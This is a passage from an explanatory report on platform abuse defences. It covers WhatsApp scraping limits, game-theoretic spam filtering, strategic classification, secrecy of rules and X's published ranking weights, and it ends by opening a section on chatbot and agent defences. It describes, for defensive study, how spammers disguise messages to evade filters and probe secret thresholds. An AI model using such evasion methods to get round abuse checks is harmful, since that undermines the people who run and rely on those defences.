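But WhatsApp left another part of its product almost unprotected. The app checks which of the phone numbers in a user's address book belong to WhatsApp accounts. For *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues generated 63 billion possible mobile numbers and checked more than 100 million an hour. They found 3.5 billion accounts, many with a public profile photo. They used one university server and five accounts and didn't try to hide, but WhatsApp stopped them only once, with a temporary ban caused by their own error. They had told WhatsApp's owner, Meta, about weak limits in September 2024, before they began. Meta didn't discuss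 the problem with them properly until a year later, when they were about to publish.

A simple cap on lookups would have caused trouble for ordinary users, because the app looks up the same people repeatedly. Someone whose phone checked 300 contacts every day for a year would make 109,500 lookups, but of only 300 accounts. WhatsApp now estimates how many different accounts each user has looked up since joining. It uses the estimate to set an upper limit for everyone and to help machine learning models identify likely scrapers, who get tighter limits. Gegenhuber and colleagues repeated their tests and confirmed that the defences were working by early October 2025.

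This is the best evidence in these studies for Gross's advice, because WhatsApp's existing detection had failed to stop a scraper that made no attempt to hide. But WhatsApp introduced the limits and the new models together, so their effects can't be separated. None of the studies directly compared a product change with a better classifier.

Jain, a security engineer at Meta, warns in the 2026 talk *Red-Teaming for Scraping* that well-resourced attackers routinely get round rate limits that only react to suspicious activity. Jain proposes judging a defence by what each record costs the attacker. WhatsApp hasn't published its limit, but suppose each account could look up 10,000 different numbers. Checking all 63 billion would then take 6.3 million accounts. At the average price of $1.02 for a WhatsApp verification code, they would cost about $6.4 million, compared with about $5 for the five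 accounts the researchers used. That would put most attackers off copying the whole directory. But it is still only about a fifth of a cent for each account found, so a scammer who wanted 100,000 numbers could easily afford them.

To combat spam, WhatsApp would also test a monthly cap on messages to people who haven't replied, Meta confirmed in October 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies*. Heise's *WhatsApp fights spam* explains that users who get close to the cap see a warning, so they may be able to avoid a block. Meta didn't disclose the size of the cap.

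If the cap were 1,000 unanswered messages a month, a spammer who got replies to 1% of their messages could send about 1,010, while someone who got replies to 80% could send 5,000. The cap may work less well against scammers who start with an innocent question, because more people reply to them.

A service can also make new users earn access to the features that attackers most want. In September 2017, English Wikipedia began a six-month trial in which only users with "confirmed" accounts could create articles (Kudpung, 2018, *ACTRIAL wrap-up*). An account is normally confirmed after four days and ten edits. After the trial, editors made the rule permanent with 88.8% support, according to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2018). The vote shows that experienced editors thought the rule was worthwhile, but newcomers, whom it inconvenienced most, were less likely to vote.

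Attackers can earn privileges, just as they can earn trust as reporters of abuse. A spammer can register 1,000 accounts, wait four days and have a program make ten trivial edits from each. A requirement that depends on other people is harder for attackers to meet. For example, a site could count an edit only after other editors have left it in place for a month, but honest newcomers would then have to wait a month too.

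## What does game theory tell a defender to do?

Attackers can respond to almost any defence. If a site requires ten edits from new users, a spammer can make them. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. A game consists of players, the moves available to each, and payoffs, the amounts each player gains or loses from every combination of moves.

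### Checking some actions at random

Suppose a service can check an action, such as a payment, or let it through unchecked. If an attack goes unchecked, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 10. A check lowers the defender's payoff by 0.5 and always catches an attack. A caught attack does no harm, and the attacker loses 4, perhaps because the service closes their account. Each cell of the table gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

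| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Check | −0.5, −4 | −0.5, 0 |
| Don't check | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this an inspection game. A player's best response is the choice that serves them best, given what the other player does. If the attacker always attacks, the defender's best response is to check everything. The attacker's best response is then to stop attacking. Once the attacks stop, the defender's best response is to stop checking, and the attacks begin again. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, that happens only when both players choose at random.

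Let c be the share of actions that the defender checks. On average, an attack earns

(1 − c) × 1 − c × 4 = 1 − 5c

This is zero when c is 20%. The attacker would always attack if c were lower and never attack if it were higher. Let a be the share of actions that are attacks. The defender loses 10a on average by leaving an action unchecked and 0.5 by checking it. These losses are equal when a is 5%. In equilibrium, therefore, the defender checks 20% of actions, 5% of actions are attacks, and the defender loses 0.5 per action.

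That is no better than checking everything, which also costs 0.5. If the cost of a check fell to 0.1, the defender would still check 20% of actions, because that rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs, but attacks would drop to 1%.

The defender can do much better by publicly committing to check 21% of actions. The attacker then loses 0.05 per attack on average, so a rational attacker stops. The defender's only loss is from the checks, 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.1 per action. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds after seeing it.

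A commitment to checking deters attackers only if they believe it. Once the attacks stop, every check looks like a waste of money, but cutting the budget would bring the attacks back. The defender doesn't have to announce the rate of checks, because attackers can estimate it from how often they get caught.

The defender has to check more often if checks miss some attacks. If a check caught only half of the attacks it examined, the defender would have to check more than 40% of actions. If it caught fewer than a fifth, even checking every action wouldn't deter the attacker.

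### A filter that expects a disguise

Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game of this kind. The filter's operator gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes and, sometimes, from measuring a feature. The spammer gains from each message delivered and loses from each change made to it. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that get a message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery.

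The earlier filter blocks messages that score above 3, and the advert for discount pills scores 7. If each added word has a cost of 1 to the spammer, the lowest-cost disguise is to add "meeting" and "attached", which lowers the score to 3 at a total cost of 2. With thousands of words that differ in weight and cost, finding the lowest-cost set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Rounding the weights makes the problem manageable. In the experiments, the average time to find a disguise was at most half a second per email.

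The operator then works backwards from the disguise. For any message x′ that arrives, the adjusted filter uses

share of spam that looks like x′ = total share of spam that the spammer would turn into x′, plus any that looks like x′ without a disguise

In the earlier table of word frequencies, about 1,150 in every million spam messages contain "pills", "discount" and "order", if words occur independently. Only 0.23 in a million also contain "meeting" and "attached", compared with 0.029 in a million legitimate messages. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a message with all five words is spam are 8 to 1. At those odds, the ordinary filter lets the message through. But if the spammer adds "meeting" and "attached" to every such advert, all 1,150 contain the five words. The odds rise to about 40,000 to 1, and the adjusted filter blocks the message.

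Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words or replace up to 20 with synonyms. The table gives results for the setting where blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing spam.

| Filter | Spam | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Undisguised | 94 | 2 |
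| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the adjusted filter completely undid the damage. The adjusted filter also blocked less legitimate mail, because if spammers disguise everything they can, a message that looks like plain spam is probably legitimate.

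That reasoning fails against a spammer who doesn't disguise their spam. Taken literally, the formula assigns zero probability to plain spam that would have been easy to disguise, so the adjusted filter would deliver it. The researchers tested the adjusted filter only on disguised spam. An operator could run the ordinary filter alongside it, but that would bring back the ordinary filter's false positives.

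The model also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek called such perfect knowledge unrealistic. The model covers only one round, in which the spammer disguises messages to get past the ordinary filter, unaware that the operator has already prepared a response.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the contest continue with a spammer who could only add words, it never settled. The spammer added a harmless word so often that the word became a sign of spam. The spammer then dropped the word, and it became harmless again. The filter's performance swung between two levels.

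### When the filter moves first

A spammer who can send test messages knows a good deal about the filter before choosing a disguise. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore treated the operator as the player who moves first. In simplified notation, the operator's task is to

choose w to minimise L(w, x*(w)), where x*(w) is the x′ that minimises A(w, x′)

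Here w is the filter's list of weights and x′ is the altered mail. L is the operator's loss, which counts mistakes and adds a penalty for large weights. A is the senders' loss, which counts blocked messages and adds a penalty for changing messages. The two optimisations are nested because the operator must work out how the senders would respond to a set of weights before judging it. If several responses are equally good for the senders, the operator plans for the most harmful one.

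In one simple version, the attacker's best response has an exact formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, considered an attacker who wants a message to score z instead of its true score s. The attacker minimises the squared distance from z plus γ times the squared size of the changes. The new score is

(γ × s + k × z) ÷ (γ + k)

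where k is the sum of the filter's squared weights. This is an average of the true score and the one the attacker wants, and large weights pull it towards the attacker's choice.

Suppose one filter gives one feature a weight of 4, so k is 16, and another gives four features a weight of 1 each, so k is 4. A message with all of these features scores 4 on both. If the attacker wants a score of 0 and γ is 4, the score falls to 0.8 on the first filter but only to 2 on the second. An operator who expects manipulation should therefore spread the weight over many features. This fits the good-word experiments, in which the more accurate filter was easier to fool because it relied heavily on particular words.

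Brückner and Scheffer tested their method on four collections of real email. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail, then tested it on the later mail in each collection, divided by date into 20 periods. This gave 80 comparisons between any two filters. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method, in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. It also beat a version that assumed the attacker wanted to do as much damage as possible, by 48 comparisons to 9. That assumption makes a filter too cautious, because a spammer wants to make money.

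These results are encouraging, but the spam may have changed for reasons unrelated to the filter. The game-based filters also had little advantage on a collection that covered only about three months. One version of the game is equivalent to an existing classifier that leaves a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail, so an operator could use that classifier without solving a game.

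### When neither side sees the other's move

Mail services don't publish their filters, so a spammer may have to choose a disguise without knowing the filter's current weights. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies this case, in which both sides move at the same time and the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium.

A defender can safely follow an equilibrium only if there is just one. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but two drivers who pick different ones will crash. Similarly, a filter from one equilibrium may do very badly against an attacker's disguise from another.

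Brückner and colleagues proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium under certain conditions, after finding a flaw in an earlier proof. Both sides' losses must be smooth and bowl-shaped, and they must curve by the same amount. The cost of changing one message mustn't depend on changes to the others, unless both sides give each message the same importance. Finally, if all messages count equally, it is enough that

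penalty on the filter's weights × spammer's cost of changing messages ≥ 1

If the spammer's cost parameter is 8, the penalty must be at least 0.125. If disguising spam becomes easier and the parameter falls to 2, the penalty must rise to at least 0.5, which forces the filter to use smaller weights. This condition is stricter than necessary, because in the researchers' tests the calculations still reached a single equilibrium when the product of the parameter and the penalty was a quarter of the required value. At an eighth or less, some runs reached different answers or none.

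They also measured what a filter gains by preparing for an attack, and what it loses if no attack comes. The table shows results on two of the four collections, using the F-measure, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1.

| Mail | Filter | Spam unchanged | Spam altered as in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | Ordinary | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Email provider | Game-based | 0.924 | 0.925 |
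| Mailing lists | Ordinary | 0.987 | 0.958 |
| Mailing lists | Game-based | 0.984 | 0.976 |

On the mailing lists, preparing the filter for the attack improved its performance noticeably when spam changed and reduced it almost not at all when spam stayed the same. On the provider's mail, the prepared filter lost more when spam stayed the same (0.033) than it gained when spam changed (0.013). An operator of that service would want to be fairly sure that the spammer behaves as the theory predicts before using it.

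The order of moves seems to matter little. In the 2011 tests on real mail, the best Stackelberg filter beat a simultaneous-move filter in 16 comparisons and lost in 14. The advantage of both kinds over an ordinary filter shrank as the training set grew to 3,200 messages, and they took up to 150 times as long to train. The tests are therefore weak evidence that either kind would help a large mail service, which has far more data.

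### Picking the filter at random

A service can keep attackers uncertain about which filter they will face, even if they know all the filters it owns. Suppose a service has two filters. Adding "meeting" and "attached" to an advert gets it past the first, and adding two other words gets it past the second. Each added word lowers the spammer's payoff by 1, and delivery raises it by 3.

The spammer can beat either filter alone by adding two words, for a profit of 1. If the service picks a filter at random for each message, an advert with two added words gets through half the time, and the spammer loses 0.5 on average. An advert with all four words always gets through, but the spammer loses 1 on it, so with a loss either way the spammer does best to give up.

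Running both filters on every message would also force the spammer to add four words, but it would block more legitimate mail. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, and they rarely block the same messages, running both would block nearly 2%, compared with 1% for choosing one at random.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extends the simultaneous-move game by having each player choose a probability distribution, from which the defender's filter or the attacker's disguise is drawn. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, the method gave a better balance between attacks caught and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers. It stayed effective even against attacks it wasn't designed for.

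Randomness protects a service only if the attacker loses something when an attempt fails. A spammer who can resend a blocked message without penalty will do so, and on average one of the two copies will get through. Retrying becomes risky if a blocked message can lead to the sender losing an account.

### Which of these games can a computer solve?

The inspection game can be solved in a few lines of arithmetic because each player has only two moves, but a defender choosing a filter has far more. With ten words, each either present or absent, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible messages. A filter can block or allow each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters, a number with 309 digits. Dalvi and colleagues gave this as their main reason for not looking for an equilibrium. They did prove that one always exists if every disguise either costs the same or is impossible, but finding it requires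 the exact probability of every possible message.

Stackelberg games are hard to solve for a different reason. A small change in the filter can make the attacker switch to a completely different disguise, so the operator's loss can jump. Improving the filter step by step may therefore lead to a poor solution. Problems like these, with one optimisation inside another, are NP-hard even when every formula is linear.

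Researchers have made progress by accepting approximate answers or by simplifying the game. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, took the first route, because an earlier general method could handle only 10 to 30 features. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Work out the attacker's best disguise for each abusive example.
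3. Add these disguised examples to the training data and retrain.
4. Repeat until the attacker has no new disguise worth using.

This usually took 5 to 20 rounds. On Enron emails described by 30 features, it did nearly as well as the exact method and ran much faster. It also works with any learning method, including neural networks. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the program finds the attacker's best possible disguise. Often it can't, and a real attacker may find a better disguise than the program did.

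Other researchers simplified the game to the version in which the attacker's response has an exact formula. Substituting that formula into the operator's problem reduces two optimisations to one. An early method solved about 30 large problems in turn. Wang and colleagues replaced these with one much smaller problem, and their method was up to 20,000 times faster.

A later change of variables turned the task into finding the point on a sphere with the smallest squared error. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve this version with a simple loop in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. Their program finds a good point while ignoring the sphere, moves it to the nearest point on the sphere, and repeats with a correction until the two points agree. They prove that the result is the best possible and report that the method is much faster than earlier ones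 on large problems.

However, the game that computers can now solve exactly is narrow. The classifier must be a weighted sum, and both sides must measure their losses as squared errors. The operator must also know what score the attacker wants and how hard it is for the attacker to make changes, and faster computation doesn't provide either fact.

### When the attacker's costs are unknown

Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the spammer's cost of changing messages by testing different values on newer mail. The choice of value made almost no difference on that mail but a large difference on mail that arrived later. They concluded that this cost is hard to estimate without future spam or other knowledge of the spammer.

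Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that most work in the field has assumed that each side knows the other's payoffs, even though attackers try to hide them. They propose a Bayesian approach called adversarial risk analysis. The defender models the attacker's decision, but gives each unknown gain or loss a range of values with probabilities. A computer can then draw many possible attackers from these ranges and work out what each would do. The defender uses the results to estimate the probability of each attack, then chooses the response with the lowest expected loss.

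For example, suppose the defender in the inspection game thinks there is a 90% chance that a successful attack earns the attacker 1, as before, and a 10% chance that it earns 2. If it earns 2, only a checking rate above 33% would deter the attacker.

| Share checked | Loss if an attack earns 1 | Loss if an attack earns 2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| 34% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
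| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A defender who was sure that attacks earned 1 would check 21% of actions. If attacks actually earned the higher amount, the attacker would attack at every opportunity and the defender would lose 8 per action, 80 times as much as planned. Checking 34% increases the planned loss only slightly and is safe in both cases. It is the better choice even if the chance of the higher gain is only 1%.

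The defender still has to estimate the probabilities, possibly from prices on the underground market for accounts or from experiments on live traffic. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021), a thesis that Rios Insua co-supervised, adapts the approach to larger models. But a defender will assign no probability to a kind of attacker they have never thought of, and more computing power won't correct that.

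Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, also drops the assumption that players are fully rational. The player who moves first acts on a guess about how the other will respond, and this guess must match the other's actual behaviour as closely as possible. Zhu illustrates this with a phishing attack in which language models play both the sender and the recipient. Zhu offers a framework for thinking about such attacks but does not show that defenders who use it catch more of them.

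### Many attackers, and moves nobody listed

Most of these models have a single opponent. Brückner and Scheffer combined all senders, honest and dishonest, into one player. This was less of a problem than it sounds, because that player mostly changed spam. When the model penalized changes least, the player added about 15 words to each spam message and removed about 18, but made only about three changes to each legitimate one. Honest senders do sometimes adapt; for example, newsletter writers may avoid words that trigger filters.

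Differences between attackers cause more trouble. In the inspection game, checking 21% of actions deters someone who earns 1 from an attack. Deterring someone who earns 10 takes more than 71%, and perhaps no rate would deter a government with political aims. Deterrence also fails against attackers who misjudge their chances, as those who rely on guesswork may. Against anyone who attacks regardless, checking 21% of actions stops only 21% of attacks.

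The models also fix the list of moves in advance. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer could add words or swap them for synonyms, but a real spammer could also put the text in a picture or send it from a stolen account. Attackers often respond to a good defence with a move that wasn't on the list, as when scrapers programmed their software to get past Instagram's new warning. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that people would always have to step in, and suggested letting engineers add new features in each round of the game.

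### What a defender can take from the theory

The exact solutions depend on doubtful assumptions, but some of the practical advice does not, such as raising the attacker's costs. If an attack earns g when it succeeds and loses l when the defender catches it, the defender has to check more than g ÷ (g + l) of all actions to make attacking unprofitable. Suppose g is 1 and the attacker loses only the price of an account. If accounts cost 0.25, the defender has to check more than 80% of actions, but if they cost 9, just over 10% is enough. The same logic favours features that are hard for attackers to change.

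Game theory also supports planning for the attacker's response before releasing a classifier. A practical way to do this is to retrain the classifier on simulated disguises, although this can make it less accurate on ordinary items, as happened with Google's file identifier.

Random checks are useful even when attacks are rare, because the checks may be why they are rare. The right rate of checking depends on what attackers stand to gain and lose, not on how many the operator caught recently.

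None of these studies describes a platform that solves such games to run its live defences. The German web host STRATO helped to fund the email research, but the papers report only experiments on stored mail. Dalvi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that heavy computation and the assumption of perfect play had significantly limited the practical use of game theory. However, companies have good reason not to publish how they choose their defences, so some may solve such games without saying so.

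Meta's system for choosing enforcement actions suggests why a platform might not need to solve a game. The system learns how attackers react by experimenting on live accounts, so nobody has to work out the attackers' payoffs, but it learns about a new trick only after someone has used it.

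## Does keeping the rules secret help, and what does it cost honest users?

Honest people respond to classifiers too. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. Parents who heard about this could buy hundreds of books and never open them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) used this example to introduce the study of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision. The subjects may be good students or reliable borrowers as well as spammers.

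### Paying for what you already deserve

In the model, the service publishes a classifier f, so this is a Stackelberg game in which the service moves first. Each person then decides whether to change their features from x to some x′. In slightly simplified notation, the best response is

the x′ that maximises v × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where v is the value of approval, f(x′) is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. People therefore never pay more than v, and they change no more than they have to.

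Suppose approval is worth $1 and raising a score by 0.1 costs 50 cents. Anyone less than 0.2 below the threshold will pay to reach it. A service that wants to approve only people with true scores of at least 0.6 therefore has to set the threshold at 0.8, because a threshold of 0.6 would let in everyone above 0.4. Someone with a true score of 0.5 would have to pay $1.50 to reach 0.8, so they give up. But an honest person with a score of 0.7 now has to pay 50 cents for an approval they already deserved.

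Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to build a nearly optimal classifier when the cost of a change is the difference between two prices, as with buying books. For arbitrary costs, the problem is NP-hard. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers altered their reviews only a little and the researchers' estimate of the costs was quite inaccurate.

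They judged a classifier by its accuracy, which doesn't count the 50 cents. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) added a second measure, the "social burden", which is the average cost that deserving people would have to pay to be approved. The table continues the example, assuming equal numbers of deserving people at every true score from 0.6 to 1.

| Threshold | Undeserving people who get in | Social burden |
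|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Those with true scores of 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Those with true scores of 0.5 to 0.6 | 6 cents |
| 0.8 | None | 25 cents |

Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, raising the threshold to make a service more accurate always increases the burden. They argue that many services should choose an intermediate threshold. Here, a threshold of 0.7 keeps out half the range of undeserving scores with a quarter of the burden.

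The burden can also fall unevenly. If raising a score by 0.1 costs some people $1 instead of 50 cents, they will pay to raise it by 0.1 at most. With the threshold at 0.8, those with true scores between 0.6 and 0.7 would give up, although they deserve approval. Milli and colleagues showed that the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the service becomes more accurate.

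A service fighting abuse can avoid some of this trade-off by choosing features that are harder for attackers to satisfy than for honest users. Keeping one account in good standing for a year takes most people no effort, whereas a spammer would have to maintain thousands. But few features place no burden on any honest user.

### Who reacts to whom?

The service doesn't always move first in practice. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) argues that the order depends on who adapts faster. A lender that revises its rules once a year moves first, and borrowers have the rest of the year to respond. But if a spam filter retrains every day and a spammer needs a month to prepare a campaign, the spammer moves first and has to choose a disguise that will still work after the filter has retrained on it. For one simple model, the paper proves that the people being judged are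 never worse off moving first, so fast retraining doesn't have to hurt them.

Retraining has its own trap, because a classifier changes the data it later learns from. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains, they looked for classifiers that are "performatively stable". If D(θ) is the data that appear when classifier θ is in use, θ is stable if

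θ = the classifier with the lowest error on D(θ)

Retraining gives no reason to change the threshold, but that doesn't make it the best choice. Suppose the service in the example starts with a threshold of 0.6, and true scores are evenly distributed. Everyone with a true score between 0.4 and 0.6 pays to show 0.6. Engineers notice that most people who show exactly 0.6 are undeserving, so they raise the threshold slightly, and people adjust again.

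If this continues in small steps, it stops at 0.7. At that point, half of those who paid to reach the threshold deserve approval, so based on the data, raising it further appears likely to reject as many deserving people as undeserving ones. A threshold of 0.8 would be more accurate, but no one can tell from data collected at 0.7 how people would respond to 0.8. Calculating the response in advance is also hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that probably no method is fast in every case, even for finding a classifier that no small change would improve.

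A ranking can also change the outcome it predicts. A post at the top of a feed gets more likes partly because it is at the top, and the ranking system then uses those likes as evidence that people like such posts.

### The case for secrecy

All these burdens arise because people know the rule. If the threshold were secret, nobody could aim for it, so the service could leave it at 0.6 and approve exactly the right people without burdening honest users.

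In practice, secrecy is never that complete, but it does help. Spammers who had to guess which words the filter counted as good needed many more of them than spammers who could test the filter, and Google's file identifier was harder to fool when the attacker had no copy of the exact model.

A service can also hide its response to an attack. Stein and colleagues gave the example of a suspected phisher on Facebook who could still see their own messages, although nobody else could. As with fake reviews that a site quietly ignores, the attacker may keep wasting effort. But attackers can check by sending messages to a second account. To keep up the deception, the service would have to recognise that account and deliver the messages to it. Stein and colleagues mention undermining such tests, but don't say how well it worked or how much time it gained.

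Delayed bans work on the same principle. Suppose a spammer tries ten versions of an advert, each from a different account. If the service bans seven of the accounts within minutes, the spammer knows which three versions to use. If it bans them a week later, along with thousands of others, the spammer may already have built a campaign around a version the service can detect. Twitter's mass suspension of fake accounts had some of this effect, since it removed stock that the sellers had already built.

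But a delayed ban gives an account more time to do harm. An account that sends 100 messages an hour would send 16,800 in a week. Delay therefore suits abuse that the service can neutralise in the meantime, such as fake likes, which it can leave out of its counts. It makes no sense for a stolen account, because the owner needs it back.

### The case against

Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions. Attackers can do this more easily than honest users, since someone with 1,000 accounts can run 1,000 tests, whereas most people apply for a loan or open a shop account once. Attackers may therefore learn a secret rule while the honest users who would have followed it do not.

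Secrecy can even make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, defined

price of opacity = error when the classifier is secret − error when it is public

They gave a condition under which this price is positive, which means publishing the rule is in the service's own interest. The running example shows how this can happen. With a public threshold of 0.8, every deserving person either passes already or pays to pass. Suppose instead that the service keeps the threshold secret and people wrongly believe it is 0.7. Those between 0.7 and 0.8 think they are safe and don't pay, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 pay only enough to reach 0.7. The service rejects both groups, who make up half of the deserving people in the example, and the second group has paid for nothing.

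So hiding a strict threshold is a bad idea if the service designed it for people who respond to it. Secrecy helps with a lenient threshold, but only until attackers discover it. If they discover a hidden threshold of 0.6, they can get in with true scores just above 0.4.

Hidden responses are particularly hard on people whom the service wrongly suspects. They could complain if their messages bounced, but when messages silently vanish, they may conclude that their friends are ignoring them, and they can't appeal a decision they don't know about. The service also loses those complaints, which help it find false positives.

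### What happened when X published its code

X has released its ranking code several times, leaving out different parts each time. The first release came on 31 March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that Twitter had withheld most of its abuse-detection code for fear of helping people game the system. But it published the weights its feed gave to predicted likes, replies and other actions. Narayanan thought it was too early to tell whether this would make manipulation easier.

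NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, a record in the US government's database of software flaws, describes groups of Twitter accounts that muted, blocked, unfollowed and reported a target together to lower its reputation score. It dates these attacks to March and April 2023. Twitter published its ranking code on March 31, so publication probably didn't start the attacks, though it may have helped outsiders understand why they worked. Twitter replied that it had deliberately let such reactions affect the ranking and that this was not a flaw.

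Later releases left out the weights. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the September 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it relied on something X hadn't published. The public code set all 30 ranking weights to zero. It also used labels that X's language model, Grok, assigned to posts, such as "spam" and "low quality", but didn't define them. Honest users could learn that these labels existed, but not how to avoid them. Some of the code no longer ran, so a careless reader could have wasted time studying a mechanism that X had abandoned.

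In January 2026, X withheld the weights again, this time "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Users still posted long guides to going viral, one with more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that nobody could draw the guides' conclusions from what X had released. Hiding the weights didn't stop people from trying to exploit the ranking, but it probably made their attempts less effective.

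On 13 August 2026, X published the weights it was actually using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them, including these:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report | −234 |

The same day, a user told followers that "one report can destroy your entire post" (Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*). X multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have taken it, so the ratio of 234 to 0.5 doesn't mean that a report cancels 468 likes. X added a note explaining this the next day. On average, a report is over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the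 report subtracts about 0.012.

This also limits what an attacker can do with the weights. According to comments in X's code, negative reactions mainly affect what the feed shows to people who behave similarly, and they count only if the post appeared in the reacting user's own feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore achieve little, though nobody outside X seems to have tested this.

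Knowing the weights is more useful to someone who can influence real readers, for instance by asking them to copy the link. X appears to have expected this. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads every release, found that X added labels in November for posts that push people to reply, share or click. By December the feed was checking for these labels, and according to X's description, a post labelled as fishing for replies would get no credit for predicted replies. The code also names a check for "copy link bait". Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty was active, because the final switch isn't public.

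X was already fighting bait before it published the weights, so its later measures don't show that publication caused the problem. In July it was using Grok to find accounts that solicited engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*. None of these reports measures how much bait there was before and after August, so they can't show whether publication increased it.

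The weights have changed since August, but not enough to make the published ones useless. By Mick's reading, the penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 to 55.72 by December. The weight of a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to 79. The value of copying a link fell from 40 likes to 28. X seems to be relying more on detecting bait than on keeping people uncertain about the formula.

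Outsiders also have to trust that the published code is the code that X runs. In July, Elon Musk promised to let outside reviewers check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### What to hide, and for how long

The value of a secret rule depends on how long attackers would take to discover it and how much honest users need to know it. A daily limit on messages is a poor secret, because a spammer can find it in one day by sending messages until the service stops them, while an honest user will run into it without warning. The service may as well publish the limit or warn people who get close to it.

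The exact weights and threshold of a spam filter are worth keeping secret, because honest users don't need them to behave well and attackers need many tests to work around them. Disguising an advert to get past one early filter took about 25,000 test messages. If new accounts cost 10 cents each and can send 20 messages a day, running that many tests in a day takes 1,250 accounts, or $125. If the service retrains its filter every week, the attacker may have to pay this every week instead of once, so secrecy is worth more when retraining is frequent.

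So most such details need to stay secret only until engineers replace them. Publishing an old filter does little harm if the new one still catches the old tricks. A secret key, like the one Gmail uses to scramble files, is different because nobody outside the company has a legitimate need for it, so it should stay secret for as long as it is in use.

The rules, and the kinds of behaviour that lower a post's ranking, are worth publishing from the start. Attackers mostly know them already, and honest users can't follow rules they haven't seen. The case for publishing X's weights is less clear. Honest users learned something about how the feed works, but everyone also learned that asking for copied links was worth trying.

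Hidden responses should usually be brief. A few hours or days may be enough to contain an attack that doubles every hour, and after that the service can tell the account's owner what happened and how to appeal, without revealing which signal it detected. X is trying a cautious version of this with a tool called Under the Hood. According to Antipov, it lets some users download a month's totals of the labels that may have limited the visibility of their account and posts. Monthly totals are too coarse to help spammers much in testing ways to evade detection. Only accounts at least a year old are eligible, which excludes spammers' new accounts but also honest newcomers, whom abuse detectors are especially likely to misjudge.

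## How are chatbots and AI agents defended against abuse?

Unlike a spam filter, which only decides whether to deliver a message, a chatbot follows instructions, and people can word an instruction in endless ways, so any text it reads might be an attack. Its answers can also do harm, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, can do more damage because it acts for its user.

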